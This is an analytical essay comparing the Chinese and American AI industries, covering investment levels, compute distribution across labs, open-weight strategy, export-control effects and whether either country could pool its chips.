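American labs had much more money to draw on. *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) puts private investment in American AI at twelve times the Chinese level around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. Schneider says foreign money has essentially left China's AI sector, so labs there depend on domestic venture funds and large Chinese companies.

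Those large companies also spend less than their American counterparts. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in a single year. Alibaba's plan understates current Chinese spending, since Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $17 billion on AI in one quarter of 2026. Even at that rate, they would average $34 billion a year each, about a fifth of the American companies' average.

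Cloud contracts concentrated American compute in a few labs. A supplier that spends tens of billions of dollars on a data centre wants a customer who can commit to paying for years, and few labs have enough revenue to do so. In China, the largest cloud companies have their own labs. Alibaba and Tencent also each bought stakes in several start-ups, which helped more of them survive but gave none of them as much compute as OpenAI.

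Provincial governments help keep the industry spread out. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. The saving is small for a company with Nvidia chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 and its share of the server costs about 10 cents an hour, while renting the chip costs about $2 an hour. The discount is worth more to a company with Chinese chips, which use more electricity for the same work.

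Large Chinese companies also tend to write their own software instead of buying it, which Ngai and Leung say is partly why China's software market is only about a quarter the size of America's. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially sell their models in China, so a company like Meituan can't build its services on Claude as an American delivery company could. But it could use a free Chinese model, so lack of access to American models doesn't fully explain why it trained its own, LongCat. Schneider says it did so because its chief executive is rich and thinks AI is cool. A large consumer company can also still afford to train a good model, though not the best.

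### Open and closed weights

Chinese labs mostly publish their models' weights and the leading American labs don't, which is the most visible difference between the two industries. The leading American labs earn money by selling access to their models, and they have enough chips to serve their customers. If they published the weights, any cloud company could sell the same models without having paid for the research. Luong adds that a lab's advantage depends on its data, infrastructure and training methods, so it has good reason to treat everything about a model as a trade secret.

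Schneider says that Chinese labs' early models were not very good, and that giving away the weights was the only way to get people to try them. Chloe Fang, the founder of a Chinese image and video company, told Ngai and Leung that companies use open models as a "global hook" to attract users, then release better closed models.

Open weights also help a lab that is short of chips. Serving a popular model takes far more compute than training it, and when the weights are public, foreign companies can supply that compute. According to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026), at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Export controls limit the chips that DeepSeek can buy, but its model runs on American chips around the world. However, the companies serving the model keep much of the revenue, although Bresnick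 writes that some reaches the Chinese developers.

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that China deliberately uses open weights, with state money, to make other countries dependent on it, and that "the monetization phase has begun". Schneider describes a strategy that companies arrived at by accident and the government adopted later. Both accounts could be right about different years. But dependence on an open model is weak, because customers who have downloaded one can keep using it without its developer or replace it with another.

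China's president, Xi Jinping, endorsed openness in a speech in July 2026. He also said that AI should be safe and controllable, and quoted from a debate held in 81 BC about whether the state should take over the salt and iron industries. Schneider thinks these passages leave room for a change of policy. The government would have to act before a release, since nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

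Some Chinese labs are already becoming less open. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private, ByteDance did the same with Seed 2.0, and Moonshot published K3 under a licence meant to earn it more of the income from the model's use. These choices fit Fang's description, since a lab has less reason to give away its best model once customers will pay for it.

The United States may also be losing its open models. Luong reported in March that Meta, whose Llama models had been the main American open models, might keep its next flagship private. The House committee found that the country has no open-weight model competitive on price and performance, and recommended building one.

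### The case for many labs

Gul argues that having many labs is in some ways a strength for China. If one or two fail, others can keep the country near the frontier. If each lab had a 30% chance of failing over some period, independently of the others, the chance of all of them failing would be about 3% with three labs and 0.2% with five.

In reality the failures would not be independent, because the Chinese labs share several weaknesses. They all need scarce chips, and a single American decision can affect most of them at once. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips located in other countries, which American rules had mostly allowed. Having five labs protects China against a bad manager or a failed training run at one lab, but much less against a rule like that.

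Gul also argues that strong Chinese models can come from unexpected places. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of a university. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens passing through OpenRouter. Moonshot is an even better example. An official who had to choose one lab to back in early 2025 would probably have picked DeepSeek, whose chatbot was taking users from Moonshot's, but in 2026 Moonshot produced the strongest Chinese model.

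Different labs can also lead in different fields. Ngai and Leung report that Chinese models held five of the top ten places in image-to-video generation. ByteDance makes Seedance, and Kuaishou, a short-video company, makes the competing Kling. A customer can use one company's model for video and another's for programming. But a frontier model has to combine several strengths, because an agent may need to program, reason and recall facts within one long task.

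### What splitting the chips costs

The main argument against dispersion is that it divides China's small supply of chips among competitors. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that Huawei's chips were spread across many developers, which made frontier-scale training harder. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one lab to match the American labs.

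A simple example shows the effect. The top five Chinese labs have about 650,000 B300-equivalents between them. Suppose that this stock belonged to one lab, to five equal labs or to ten, and that every lab used half its chips to serve users, a quarter for a 90-day final training run and a quarter for experiments. Suppose also that each lab needed 10,000 chips for basic experiments that every other lab was running too. At the speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek and OpenAI, the results would be:

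| Labs | Chips per lab | Largest run in 90 days | Chips for new experiments, all labs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650,000 | 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 152,500 |
| 5 | 130,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 112,500 |
| 10 | 65,000 | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 62,500 |

With ten labs, the largest run would be a tenth as big as with one, and repeated experiments would take up more than half of the chips set aside for research. The figure of 10,000 chips is an assumption, and nobody outside the labs knows how much work they repeat.

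Publication reduces the waste. For example, Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes a network design similar to DeepSeek-V3's, so Moonshot did not have to find that design for itself. If shared results halved each lab's basic experiments to 5,000 chips, ten labs would have 112,500 chips for new work instead of 62,500. If Chinese labs become more secretive, they will lose some of this benefit. However, publishing does not increase the size of the largest training run, because it doesn't give a lab access to another lab's chips.

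A lab with more compute does research faster, but not in proportion. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. By that rule, a lab with the chips of five equal labs would work a little over twice as fast as each of them. Combining the labs would therefore speed up progress if they were mostly repeating one another's work, but could slow it if they were making different discoveries and sharing them.

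American labs also repeat one another's work, and they share less about it than Chinese labs do. They can sustain this duplication because each has enough chips for both large training runs and many experiments. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that plentiful compute lets the United States try more approaches.

### Whether either country could pool its compute

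China's government could try to combine several labs' chips for one project. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow its AI development, and the first objection he lists is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't.

He calculates that if China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match that effort and still have about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else. With nine units of compute to China's one, the United States would use 0.5 and have 8.5 left, while China would have 0.5 left. But this treats American compute as a single pool, when it is controlled by competing companies. A harder test is whether one American lab could match the pooled Chinese effort.

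At the end of 2025, China might not have been able to pool enough compute to match what OpenAI had for research. Half of the compute available to China was about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, compared with perhaps 900,000 for OpenAI's research, but China could not have used all of that compute for one project. More than a quarter of China's total compute was in rented data centres abroad, and many of the chips at home were H20s, which are poor for training. Nvidia and Huawei chips also need different software, and slow connections between cities make it hard to train one model across them.

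A merger of the top five Chinese labs is easier to imagine. Together they would have 650,000 B300-equivalents, less than half the average for the top five American labs. Even if the merged lab stopped serving users and used every chip for research, it would have less research compute than OpenAI, assuming OpenAI still uses half of its 1.8 million B300-equivalents for research. The merged lab could probably train much larger models than any Chinese lab can now, but it would not overtake the largest American labs by size alone.

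CSIS predicted that China would probably centralise its chips, pointing to the National Unified Computing Power Network, which the government launched in 2022 to share computing capacity across the country. Such a network can send separate jobs to idle data centres, but it doesn't make it easier to train one model across distant sites. Morales (2026) reports in *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* that the government also brought chip and satellite companies into an alliance in June 2026 to build data centres in orbit. The alliance shows that the government can organise competitors around shared infrastructure, though there is no public sign of a similar alliance among the model labs.

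Chinese policy could still change quickly. Schneider compares the government's attitude to AI with its early response to Covid, when it went rapidly from dismissing the problem to imposing lockdowns. The simplest way to pool resources would be to send all of Huawei's new chips to one lab, which would not require a merger. But Huawei makes few chips, and the government would have to pick the right lab and disappoint the others.

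American labs already share compute by renting it to one another. Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's Colossus 1 gave it the use of hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents from a competitor, without any government order. A full merger of leading labs would face competition law, and founders with controlling votes would have to agree to it. In a national emergency, the Defense Production Act could let the president give priority to a government project's chip orders. OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. None of these steps is needed to match China's current labs, since each of the largest American labs is bigger than the top five Chinese labs put together.

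### What would shorten the lists

Tighter chip supply is the most immediate threat to the number of Chinese labs. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that companies were rushing to rent chips abroad after the House of Representatives passed a bill against remote access. The Commerce Department issued its own rule days later. The rule's effect depends on enforcement. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Rhodium Group considers the most likely course to be one between strict enforcement and a deal with China.

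If the rule holds, Alibaba and ByteDance will lose access to the kind of chips they used to train their latest models. They would then need more of the capacity inside China and could outbid the start-ups for it. MiniMax and Z.ai, which depend on outside suppliers, would be in the weakest position.

A crackdown on distillation would also affect some labs more than others. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese labs' abilities into those that come from domestic compute, talent and data and those that come from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and purchased reinforcement learning environments. Labs that pre-train large models themselves would lose less if the United States cut off these sources. Nobody has measured the two parts for each lab, so it is hard to say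 which labs would drop out.

Rising costs would favour the platform companies. A follower now needs an estimated $1 billion to $3 billion a year. If that tripled, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could still pay. The roughly $23 billion from DeepSeek's two funding rounds would last at least two and a half years, the $7.5 billion that Moonshot raised in 2026 between ten months and two and a half years, and the $2.1 billion that Z.ai hoped to raise in Shanghai about three to eight months. Alibaba already owns part of both Moonshot and Z.ai, so it would be a natural buyer if either ran short of money.

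Meituan and Xiaomi are consumer companies whose main businesses don't depend on selling models, so either could stop training its own once a free model is good enough. They will have more reason to continue if the best Chinese models become private or expensive.

The greatest risk for the leading American labs is that their revenue won't keep up with their spending. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^28 FLOP would cost about $16 billion. If final runs took the same share of research spending as at OpenAI in 2024, total research spending would be nearly $170 billion. Anthropic's known commitments from late 2027 to 2030 average about $117 billion a year, which also has to cover serving customers. Cheaper chips would reduce the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI would still find it harder to pay than Google or Meta, which have other income. Free Chinese models also hold down revenue by limiting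 what American labs can charge for all but their best models.

If SpaceX rented out too many of its chips, SpaceXAI could drop off the list of frontier labs without running out of money. A failure at OpenAI or Anthropic would remove little compute from the country, because cloud companies own most of the chips those labs use and could rent them to the remaining labs. The United States would then have even fewer frontier labs, but those left could be larger.
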